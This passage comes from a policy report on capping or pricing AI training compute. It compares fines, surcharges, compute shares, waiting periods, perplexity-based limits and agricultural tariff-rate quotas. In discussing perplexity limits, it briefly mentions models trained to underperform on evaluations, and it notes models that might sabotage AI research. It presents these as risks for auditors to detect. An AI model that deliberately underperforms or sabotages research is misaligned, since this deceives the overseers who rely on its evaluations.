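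| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after they removed it. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a similar study that the same two researchers ran at ten centres for 18 weeks. Late arrivals rose again under the same fine and didn't fall when it ended. This time the researchers also had data on individual families, which showed that lateness increased most among those who had often been late before.

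*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, summarises one explanation, that the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something parents could buy. The model in the original paper puts more weight on what parents learned from the fine. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as the exclusion of their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they would face, and removing it didn't bring back the uncertainty.

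A soft cap would give developers the same information, because the law would specify what they must pay to exceed the limit. If the fine had its effect by removing a fear of worse penalties, a government could preserve that fear by reserving the power to halt a run even after the developer has paid. That power might not help if the fine instead had its effect by making lateness feel acceptable.

There is good reason to doubt that large AI developers would respond as the parents did. The fine was small, and Gneezy and Rustichini suppose that no parent would come late if it were very large. A surcharge of billions of dollars would matter far more to a developer. The parents also knew the teachers they kept late, whereas a company deals with a regulator through lawyers and accountants and is used to comparing the cost of a rule with the gain from breaking it.

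The parents were also holding back before the fine, and the fine weakened that restraint. Few developers now hold back from large training runs out of consideration for anyone, so a surcharge on currently unrestricted compute would have little restraint to weaken. The experiment is more relevant to a government that already forbids runs above some size and is considering selling permission for them. Even then, it shows only that a small charge can backfire, not how large a charge would have to be to avoid this.

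### A race that a surcharge may not stop

Developers may want more compute mainly because their rivals have it. Aguirre describes companies racing for a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output, and governments that fear a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which developers that worry about the risks continue because they expect others to do so even if they stop.

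Suppose two developers can each stay within their allowance or pay for a much larger run. Being ahead is worth 100, which they split equally if they are level. The larger run normally costs 10, and the surcharge adds 20. The table shows what one developer ends up with.

| | Rival stays within its allowance | Rival exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the allowance | 50 | 0 |
| Exceed it | 70 | 20 |

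Each developer gains by exceeding its allowance whatever its rival does, so both exceed it. Neither gets ahead, and each ends up 30 worse off than if both had stayed within their allowances. The surcharge would deter them only if it were above 40, which would bring the cost of the larger run above 50. Below that level, it raises revenue and keeps out a third developer that could have paid 10 for the larger run but not 30. An effective hard cap would hold both developers at the limit and leave them with 50 each, so both would prefer it to the surcharge.

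The example also weakens the claim that payments above the cap show what compute is worth. Each developer would pay up to 50 to avoid falling behind, but the two together gain nothing from the larger runs, so their payments would greatly overstate the value of letting both expand.

A surcharge looks better if developers can adjust their compute gradually. Suppose a developer that uses x units against a rival's y units receives 100·x/(x + y) and pays c for each unit. It adds compute until the gain from another unit, 100·y/(x + y)², falls to c, so two identical developers use 25/c units each. If a surcharge raises the price from 1 to 2 for units above a small allowance, each uses 12.5 units instead of 25. They are still racing, and neither has gained on the other.

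The competitive argument is therefore strongest where only a large jump in compute can put a developer ahead. Where smaller increases also help, a surcharge could slow the race without ending it. A hard cap works only on the developers it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### What a hard cap costs if the level is wrong

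Aguirre's and MIRI's limits differ by a factor of a thousand, so a government that wanted a hard cap could easily choose the wrong level. Calero warns that a cap set too low could devastate the industry, and one set too high would do little until developers reached it. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

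They and Aguirre reply that moving too fast would be a worse mistake than waiting too long. In Aguirre's view, if governments wait too long, almost everyone can still enjoy the benefits later, but if they move too fast, they may be unable to recover. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". People who die in the meantime would never receive the benefits, so the strength of the reply depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The reply is hard to reject if the chance is 10 per cent, but if it is a tiny fraction of that, delay could easily do more harm than it prevents.

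Regular revision can correct some errors in the limit. Miotti would have governments review it at least once a year. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This makes it easier to tighten the limit quickly, but either country could keep a needlessly strict limit in place by refusing to relax it.

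The overhang Calero describes would also build up under these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, which is one reason they would also restrict research on AI algorithms. They would try to prevent a sudden rebound by requiring any country that left the treaty to give 12 months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

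### When a fine is the only penalty

A hard cap deters developers only as much as the penalty for breaking it does. If the penalty is a fixed fine F and the chance of detection is q, a developer that cares only about money will exceed the cap whenever it expects to gain more than q·F. A fixed fine can restrain a developer less than a surcharge would, because the fine is the same whether the developer exceeds the cap by 10 per cent or tenfold.

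The EU AI Act contains no compute cap, but it illustrates the difference between a fine and a power to intervene. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €50 billion is €1.5 billion. If the EU added a limit on training compute and backed it only with this fine, the company could treat €1.5 billion as the price of a larger run. Aguirre expects lawsuits against AI companies to take years and end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies", so he also wants executives to be personally liable.

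The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. That could cost a developer far more than the fine, and paying the fine wouldn't restore its European sales. But the developer would still have the model, and could use it internally or sell it elsewhere. Aguirre similarly argues that the Act as a whole can keep dangerous systems out of Europe but doesn't prevent anyone from developing them, and that its enforcement against American companies is weak.

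If the harm comes from the model's existence, the authorities need to stop the run before it finishes. Miotti would have governments regularly test their ability to halt a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit, and Aguirre would let courts order a halt. But if the only penalty for ignoring a court order is another fine, a developer can pay it and continue. Aguirre's chip licences avoid this problem, provided nobody defeats the hardware, because the chips stop working without permission, however much the developer is willing to pay.

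## The case against capping or pricing training compute

Some critics reject both hard and soft caps. They may think governments should leave training compute alone because AI brings large benefits and nobody has shown that the harm from extra compute outweighs them. Or they may accept that AI development could need limits but want to limit something other than compute.

### Objections to a tax on compute

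Most published objections are to a general compute tax, which would make computing more expensive for everyone who builds or uses AI. Its supporters want to slow automation or replace lost revenue from wage taxes. A surcharge on frontier training would be paid by a handful of developers and would be meant to restrain them, so only some of the objections apply to it.

The main objection is lost productivity. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, cites official projections that American labour productivity will grow by 1.4 per cent a year from 2025 to 2035. In the 1960s it often grew by more than 3 per cent. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap, but thinks a tax would discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting it. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that governments tax cigarettes because they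 want people to smoke less, whereas less use of AI would slow progress in medicine and engineering.

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, supports this objection with economic theory. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that governments should generally tax final consumption rather than the goods firms use to produce other goods, because taxing those inputs distorts production and reduces output. Compute is an input to drug discovery, fraud detection and much else. Albrecht and the Reason Foundation both quote the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who liken a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

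A surcharge on frontier training wouldn't raise the price of a drug company's own computing. Albrecht expects higher training costs to reach everyone who uses the resulting model, but developers may respond by training less. In the worked example, a surcharge of 1 reduces the firm's total spending on compute from 100 to 75. Customers would then lose mainly because better models would arrive later. They might pay less for existing models if developers used the spare chips to run those models.

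Diamond and Mirrlees's result also assumes that using the input does not harm outsiders. If it does, the standard remedy is a tax equal to the harm each additional unit causes. Albrecht accepts this principle but points out that compute may instead benefit outsiders, because companies learn from one another's training and later inventors build on the technology without paying the firms that developed it. In that case, the same principle implies that governments should subsidise compute. Albrecht does not recommend a subsidy, because he distrusts confident claims about either harms or benefits to outsiders.

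In the worked example, cutting the firm's use from 100 units to 25 costs it about 64, and the government collects nothing to offset the loss. The cut is therefore worthwhile only if the 75 forgone units would have done an average of at least 0.85 of harm each, or 85 per cent of their ordinary price. If each unit would also have brought outsiders a benefit of 1, the harm must exceed 1.85. Nobody has measured the harm or the benefit to outsiders, and whether the cut is worthwhile again depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is.

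The objection that AI development would move abroad applies at least as strongly to frontier training, since training doesn't have to happen near customers. Albrecht mentions Canada and the Gulf states as destinations, and ITIF adds Brazil and Mexico. A government could count a developer's compute worldwide, so that moving a data centre would save the developer nothing, but it would still have no control over foreign developers.

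ITIF probably goes too far in concluding that a tax would do little to slow AI globally. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Slower American progress would leave them less to copy. The paper estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, although the American lead in capabilities is only four to eight months. An American surcharge could therefore delay global progress somewhat, but probably not by several years.

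Albrecht also doubts that legislators could define taxable compute. A narrow definition would let companies relabel their work, and a broad one would tax everything with a processor. A large allowance would exempt phones and games consoles but would not prevent relabelling. Any exemption, such as one for medical AI, would attract lobbying.

Gordon and Patel, who write for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax cannot both raise a lot of money and do much to slow AI. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to support displaced workers with the proceeds. It matters much less for a surcharge meant to restrain compute use, which can work even if nobody pays it. Raising money and restraining use also conflict less than Gordon and Patel suggest, since revenue in the worked example keeps rising until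 the surcharge has halved compute use.

ITIF's other two arguments are irrelevant to a surcharge meant to prevent a catastrophe. It argues that automation hasn't eroded the tax base, and that mass unemployment is unlikely because at most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk. These arguments would matter if the government wanted the surcharge to give workers time to adjust.

### Limits on how developers divide their compute

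Gordon and Patel also note that a tax on training compute has a shrinking base, because training keeps getting more efficient. A surcharge would lose force for the same reason. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed regulation in June 2026 that would use compute only as an initial filter. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic proposes to later replace the compute figure with a measure of capability.

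Compute still matters despite efficiency gains. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in an earlier OpenAI essay that algorithmic progress tends to follow access to compute.

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had called for tools to pace AI development, the AI Futures Project proposed starting with a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models for outside customers (external inference), leaving none for training. Companies could still stockpile training data in advance, and their staff could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

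After the pause, companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for external inference and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Auditors with access similar to an employee's would check these shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, since they could otherwise get their customers to do part of the research.

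The auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the compute meant for safety research to improve its models would bear the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But if it had to publish too much, it might keep its best methods out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the share at about 5 per cent and raise it once the arrangement worked.

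A developer could still pay to use more compute for research under this rule, because the limit is a share of its total. Suppose it has a million chips, of which 50,000 may work on capabilities. To add another 10,000, it must acquire 200,000 chips, put 140,000 of them to work for customers and use 50,000 for published safety research. Let p be the ordinary price of a unit of compute and r the revenue from a unit of inference. If the safety research has no commercial value, each extra unit of capabilities research costs:

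p + 5p + 14(p − r)

If inference just breaks even, r equals p and each unit costs six times the ordinary price. In the worked example, a price of 6 reduces use from 100 units to about 17. If the company has to cut prices to find enough customers, and inference brings in 10 per cent less than it costs, each unit costs 7.4 times the ordinary price.

The minimum shares therefore act like a steep tax on capabilities research from the first unit, except that what companies give up goes to public research instead of the treasury. They don't limit the total, so a company that doubles its chips may double its research. The AI Futures Project also objects that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The project would rather slow progress later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

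### A delay and a limit on risk

As an alternative to minimum shares, the AI Futures Project would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. It would also give the public time with a model before the model could speed up or sabotage research. The rule would have the largest effect if AI was greatly accelerating its own development, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to oppose the rule.

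A company can't pay to shorten the nine months. It could hire more researchers or run more copies of an older model, but neither would give it the newest model's abilities. The definition is the weak point, because auditors would have to decide when a model was assisting AI research, and a company that updates its models continually could dispute when training ended.

The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule would limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which would have to stay below a threshold of, for example, 1 per cent a month. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months, the combined chance of a catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. If the slowdown stretched that period to 30 months, the chance would be about 60 per cent, so the threshold would have to fall as development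 took longer to keep the total risk from rising.

Under this rule, a company could gain room to expand by spending on safety. It might monitor its models more closely, or choose a design that needs ten times the compute but is easier to control. Unlike paying a surcharge, this reduces the danger, at least if the assessors judge it correctly. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable estimates, and warns that a government could use such judgements to punish a company it disliked. Bribery is possible under compute shares too, but it is easier to expose because a company either meets its share or doesn't.

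### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on capability itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If q₁, q₂ and so on up to q_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

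log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and better models have lower scores on both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent has a log-perplexity of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures this on text that it keeps out of training, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot of the company's own code. The third column below converts OpenAI's scores into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming, as is usual, that the scores use natural logarithms.

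| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring models, which relies on reading their written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he gave no figure for the limit and no starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he left open who would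 verify the limit.

Compared with a compute cap, a perplexity limit has the advantage that better algorithms don't loosen it. A developer that reaches the same score with a tenth of the compute still has to stop there. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.)

Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in measuring models by perplexity. Developers use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It leaves out progress after pre-training, including the step-by-step reasoning that has greatly improved recent models. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability.

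Comparing scores is even harder because the differences that matter are small. Pachocki's next range is only 0.02 wide, and a change in how a developer splits text into tokens could shift the score by more than that. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable.

A limit based on perplexity can miss much of a developer's progress. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and other work after pre-training, so a limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed most of it.

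Developers could not pay to exceed a perplexity limit, but a rich one could spend more on progress that perplexity doesn't measure, and it could also manipulate the score. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code worse than their general abilities would suggest, because of what OpenAI trained them on. A developer could produce the same effect deliberately by excluding training data that resembles the test. The "other measurements" in his proposal would have to detect both the unmeasured progress and the manipulation, and developers could manipulate those measurements too, for example by training a model to underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect deliberate underperformance by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research.

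Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, broadened the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor their models. Altman and Brockman consider perplexity, together with other evaluations, the most promising basis for the thresholds. They want common standards partly because OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

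None of this is yet a rule that a company could break. Altman called it a "high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces. If developers could pass a threshold only by showing that they can monitor the model, money would help them only by improving their monitoring. This would hold only if someone other than the developer judged the evidence.

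### Anthropic's proposed laws and waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own proposals the same day. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build it and societies govern it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He would instead block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

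Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the other elements of the CEO's proposed legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, considers this too weak and wants to outlaw AI that humans can't control.

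The AI Futures Project suggests a wait of nine months, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

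Anthropic chose both delays and can change them. Amodei has said the company may lengthen the 14 days over time, but competition could also lead it to shorten them. A legally required waiting period would be harder to escape, since a developer couldn't pay to end it early. But it would restrict only how developers used their newest model. During the 60 to 90 days, a developer with enough money could run far more experiments with an older model.

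## How importers and their customers responded to tariff-rate quotas

Since the 1990s, governments have priced farm imports much as a soft cap would price compute. They agreed in a round of world trade talks to replace outright limits on farm imports with tariffs. Some of the new tariffs would have kept out all imports, so governments also agreed to admit a minimum quantity at a lower rate. *Agricultural Market Access Under Tariff-Rate Quotas* (Beckman, Gale and Lee, 2021) counts 1,125 of these tariff-rate quotas among 40 members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2016. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Do Tariff Rate Quotas Function as Intended by the World Trade Organization* puts their share of world farm trade at only 5 to 7 per cent by volume.

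Tariff-rate quotas had nearly the opposite purpose to a compute cap. Trade officials wanted the quotas to let goods in, so they treat an unfilled quota as a problem, whereas a regulator capping compute would be pleased if developers used less than their allowance.

### What it costs to exceed a quota

Anyone may import any amount at the higher tariff, but *Learning from Financial Markets* (2004), a paper on auctioning quotas, notes that many of these tariffs are prohibitive. The table shows how much the rates vary. The Chinese rates are from Beckman and colleagues. The others are the maximum rates each country may charge, as listed in *Tariff-Rate Quotas, Rent-Shifting and the Selling of Domestic Access* (Larue, Lapan and Gervais, 2010). The last column compares the cost, including tariff, of a unit imported above the quota with that of a unit imported within it.

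| Quota | Tariff within the quota | Tariff above it | Cost above the quota ÷ cost within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, apples and pears | 13.5% | 28.8% | 1.1 |
| China, wheat | 1% | 65% | 1.6 |
| Canada, milk and cream | 7.5% | 241% | 3.2 |
| South Korea, manioc | 20% | 887% | 8.2 |
| Norway, milk and cream | 399% | 339% | 0.9 |

In the worked example for compute, a firm stayed within its allowance only if compute beyond the allowance cost at least four times the ordinary price. A smaller multiple can be enough to keep out milk imports above the quota, because customers can buy domestic milk instead. If all of a developer's compute counts towards its cap, it has no such alternative, so a multiple that works for milk may be too low for compute.

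Norway's milk quota has a higher tariff within the quota than above it. Larue and colleagues explain why a government might want this. The extra tariff on the first units works like an entry fee. Once a foreign supplier has paid it, only the lower tariff on further units affects how much the supplier sells. In their model, the government can set the fee to take the supplier's whole profit without changing how much it sells. A government could charge developers the same way and raise a lot of revenue, but the fee wouldn't reduce the compute use of any developer that stayed in the market.

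Governments also often choose not to charge the higher tariff. Beckman and colleagues report that for 35 per cent of the quotas, importers can bring in unlimited quantities at the in-quota rate or less. Trade rules allow this because they set only a maximum tariff. A government could likewise waive a compute surcharge if it became more worried about the price of AI than about its risks.

### Who keeps the gain from the lower tariff

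If the higher tariff applies, the government must decide who may import at the lower one. For 22 per cent of quotas, importers apply for licences. Governments auction some quotas and allocate others according to how much each importer has bought in the past, with each method covering about 7 per cent. For 4 per cent, the lower tariff goes to whoever imports first. The rest use other methods or a mixture.

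The right to import at the lower tariff can be valuable. Suppose a good costs 100 on the world market, with no tariff within the quota and a tariff of 50 per cent above it. If importers bring in more than the quota, the good sells for 150 at home, because the last units cost that much to import. An importer with a licence to import within the quota pays only 100 and gains 50 on each unit. Economists call this gain quota rent. If imports exactly fill the quota, the domestic price settles between 100 and 150. If imports fall short of the quota, the price is 100 and the licence is worth nothing.

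An importer with a free licence can keep the rent, unless a foreign supplier with enough bargaining power raises its price. If the government auctions licences competitively, it collects most of the rent. Customers get none of it, because once imports exceed the quota, they pay the higher price on every unit, including those imported at the lower tariff.

A developer with its own compute allowance is in effect both importer and customer, so it would keep the gain from the allowance. But many AI companies rent their chips from cloud providers. If the providers held the allowances, they could charge the over-cap price for all their compute and keep the difference.

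### How full the quotas are

A quota's fill rate is the quantity imported divided by the quota. The average fill rate was 56 per cent in 2014 to 2016, but few quotas were near that average. According to Beckman and colleagues, 36 per cent of quotas had fill rates of 20 per cent or less between 2006 and 2015, and 40 per cent had fill rates above 80 per cent.

A low fill rate may simply mean that nobody wants the imports. To check this, Beckman and colleagues compared domestic and world prices for 249 quotas, using data up to 2015. They calculated

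(domestic price − world price) / world price − in-quota tariff

and took a positive result as a sign that importers could profit by bringing in more at the lower tariff. They counted a quota as well filled if imports reached 65 per cent of it, a threshold from a WTO decision of 2013.

| | More imports at the lower tariff would not pay | More imports at the lower tariff would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Imports at least 65% of the quota | 19% of quotas | 22% of quotas |
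| Imports below 65% of the quota | 46% of quotas | 13% of quotas |

The quota quantity did not limit imports for about two-thirds of the quotas (the left-hand column). Some importing countries produce the good cheaply themselves, as the United States does with beef. Others, such as Switzerland with dairy products, have an in-quota tariff high enough to discourage imports on its own. These quotas resemble a compute cap that developers would not reach anyway.

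The 22 per cent in the top right are quotas that appear to have restricted imports, including China's cotton and sugar quotas and the American sugar quota. The study doesn't show how often importers exceeded a quota and paid the higher tariff, because it records any fill rate above 100 per cent as 100.

The remaining 13 per cent are harder to explain. Under the simple price schedule, a firm that gains from another unit at the ordinary price keeps buying at least until it reaches its allowance. Yet in more than a third of the cases where importing more would have been profitable (13 of 35 percentage points), importers used less than two-thirds of the quota.

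### Why importers leave a profitable quota unused

China's wheat quota, at 9.6 million tonnes, is the largest tariff-rate quota in the world, but importers filled only 30 to 50 per cent of the country's quotas for wheat, corn and medium-grain rice. Beckman and colleagues estimated that domestic prices exceeded the cost of imports by 70 to 150 per cent for the Chinese goods they studied. On those figures, grain importers could have made money even after paying the 65 per cent tariff, so something else must have kept the grain out.

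China reserves part of each grain quota for state trading companies. Other importers must apply for a licence, and their past imports count towards the decision. The United States challenged this system at the WTO. A soft cap can become more like a hard cap if officials control who may use the allowance or exceed it.

Licences can also go to firms that don't need them. *The Economics of Two-Tier Tariff Rate Import Quotas* (Boughner, de Gorter and Sheldon, 2000) attributes some of the inefficiency to licences that importers can't trade and to quotas reserved for particular exporting countries. If a licence holder has no use for its share and can't sell it, that part of the quota goes unused.

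Uncertainty can have a similar effect where the lower tariff goes to whoever arrives first. Importers may not know how much of the quota is left, and cautious ones may stay away if they think it is nearly full. *Global agricultural supply chains under tariff-rate quotas* (Hezarkhani, Arisian and Mansouri, 2023) discusses this explanation but shows that importers who don't mind risk may instead bring in too much.

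Price comparisons can also mislead, because food safety rules keep out some imports whatever the tariff and can cause the same price gap as a badly run quota. Beckman and colleagues can't separate the two causes.

Most of these obstacles would disappear if each developer automatically received its own compute allowance. They could return if developers had to apply for it, as buyers in many countries would have had to under the AI Diffusion Rule. Compute use might then stay well below the official limit because licensing was slow or selective, and the regulator could easily credit the surcharge instead.

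### Beef importers who exceeded their quota

Importers of fresh beef into the European Union and the United Kingdom exceeded their quotas. Using customs data for 2018 to 2020, Hezarkhani and colleagues found that importers brought in an average of about 36,000 tonnes per quota period, some 8,000 tonnes over the combined limit. Part of the quota was tariff-free on a first-come, first-served basis. Another part required a licence and cost about €1,500 a tonne. The researchers estimated the tariff above the quota at about €4,500 a tonne.

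Some importers paid the €4,500 rate while others left licences for the €1,500 rate unused. Hezarkhani and colleagues attribute this to the order in which shipments arrived. Licence holders who came early used the free quota and saved their licences. By the time importers without licences arrived, the free quota was used up, and they had to pay the highest rate.

These importers also had to commit to a shipment before they knew which tariff they would pay, since beef takes four to six weeks to arrive from Australia by sea. Suppose ten shipments can enter without a tariff, any others are charged €4,500 a tonne, and each importer earns €1,000 a tonne before tariffs. If twelve importers each send a shipment and the shipments arrive in random order, each importer has a two-in-twelve chance of paying the tariff. The expected tariff is then €750 a tonne, so all twelve shipments are worth sending.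 A thirteenth would raise the expected tariff to about €1,040, so nobody sends one. Imports therefore exceed the quota by 20 per cent, even though no importer would knowingly pay the higher tariff.

A developer with its own allowance and an accurate meter wouldn't make this mistake, but developers that shared a national allowance might, particularly if they had to order chips or start long training runs before they knew how much of the allowance was left.

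Importers also changed the timing of customs clearance, bringing a surge of beef through at the start of each quota period. Hezarkhani and colleagues infer that most of this beef had arrived earlier and waited in bonded warehouses, where goods can stay without the importer paying the tariff. They estimate that storage cost €250 to €500 a tonne, far less than the €4,500 it could save. Chilled beef keeps for about 20 weeks, so importers could usually wait.

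The volumes and customs dates are observed, but the explanations for them come from a model the researchers fitted to this market. In their simulations, raising the tariff on imports above the quota reduces both those imports and the government's revenue. The best combination they report raises that tariff to €12,000 a tonne and moves a third of the licensed quantity into the free quota. Under it, simulated imports fall from about 120 per cent of the quota to 85 per cent, and revenue rises from about €110 million to €175 million.

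A yearly compute allowance would give developers a similar reason to wait. A developer that had used up its allowance in November could start its next large run in January, or divide the run between two years. It can't store unused computing time as importers store beef, but while it waited it could use its chips to serve customers, if inference doesn't count towards the cap. Developers would then stay within the cap each year, but training would surge at the start of the next. A limit on total use over a rolling twelve-month period would reduce the incentive to wait for a particular date.

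### When suppliers can enter or leave

So far, for a firm that exceeds its allowance, the size of the allowance has affected only profit. But that profit may determine whether the firm stays in the market. *A Comparison of Partial Equilibrium Models of Tariff Rate Quotas* (Hallren and Riker, 2017) examines this with two models, using round numbers for illustration instead of data from a real industry. Hallren and Riker worked at the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency that studies trade.

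In both models, buyers initially spend 100 on a product: 60 on domestic goods, 30 on imports that will be subject to the quota, and 10 on other imports. The quota is 5 units. The elasticity of substitution is 4, so buyers switch readily when one source becomes more expensive. The first model has a fixed set of suppliers. In the second, suppliers have fixed costs and enter or leave until profits are zero. The table shows the change in imports subject to the quota.

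| Tariff within the quota | Tariff above it | Fixed suppliers | Suppliers can enter or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | −44.8% | −56.9% |
| 0% | 30% | −58.4% | −69.5% |
| 20% | 20% | −44.8% | −65.1% |

When suppliers are fixed, a tariff-rate quota that importers exceed has the same effect on imports as a flat tariff at the higher rate. One would expect this result from the price schedule for compute.

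If suppliers can leave, the flat tariff cuts imports by more. Under the quota, each supplier saves

(higher tariff − lower tariff) × price × quota / number of suppliers

compared with paying the higher tariff on everything. The saving doesn't encourage a supplier to sell more, but it helps to cover fixed costs, so more suppliers remain. Imports end up about 24 per cent higher than under the flat tariff.

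The effect could be stronger for compute. In Hallren and Riker's model, a new supplier takes a share of the existing quota, which reduces the other suppliers' saving. If each developer has its own allowance, a new developer doesn't reduce the others' saving. In the worked example, with a surcharge of 1 and an allowance of 25, the firm pays 75 in total, 25 less than if all its use were taxed. A saving of that size could keep a struggling developer in business. A government that feared a monopoly in AI would welcome that, but one that wanted fewer companies near the frontier might prefer a tax from the first unit.

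The large fall in imports applies less well to compute. A 20 per cent tariff cuts imports by nearly half because buyers have close substitutes. In the worked example for compute, the firm's total spending stays the same whatever the price, so a 20 per cent price increase cuts use by only about 17 per cent.

### A simulated quota on soap

A regulator must also set the quota before it knows how much firms will want. *Tariff Rate Quotas under Uncertainty* (Riker, 2024), a paper from the same agency, simulates this problem using real industry data and a hypothetical quota on American imports of soap and detergents in 2018. The United States imported 350 to 375 million kilograms of these products a year between 2015 and 2017.

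In Riker's model, customers choose between imported and domestic soap, and domestic firms enter the market until their profits are zero. He uses the industry's costs and sales to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 1.63. He then draws 10,000 possible combinations of import prices and total spending for 2018, based on how both had changed over the previous two years. For each draw, he works out whether imports would fall short of the quota, exactly fill it or exceed it. The table gives the median change in imports.

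| Quota (million kg) | Extra tariff of 10% above the quota | Extra tariff of 20% above the quota |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −14.3%, quota exceeded | −22.5%, exactly filled |
| 325 | −14.3%, quota exceeded | −16.0%, exactly filled |
| 350 | −9.6%, exactly filled | −9.6%, exactly filled |
| 375 | −3.1%, exactly filled | −3.1%, exactly filled |
| 400 | No change, not filled | No change, not filled |

As in the price schedule for compute, the size of the quota doesn't affect how much importers bring in as long as they exceed it (quotas of 300 and 325 at the lower tariff), and the extra tariff doesn't affect the amount as long as they exactly fill the quota (quotas of 350 and 375). A regulator that can't predict demand therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the quota or the extra tariff.

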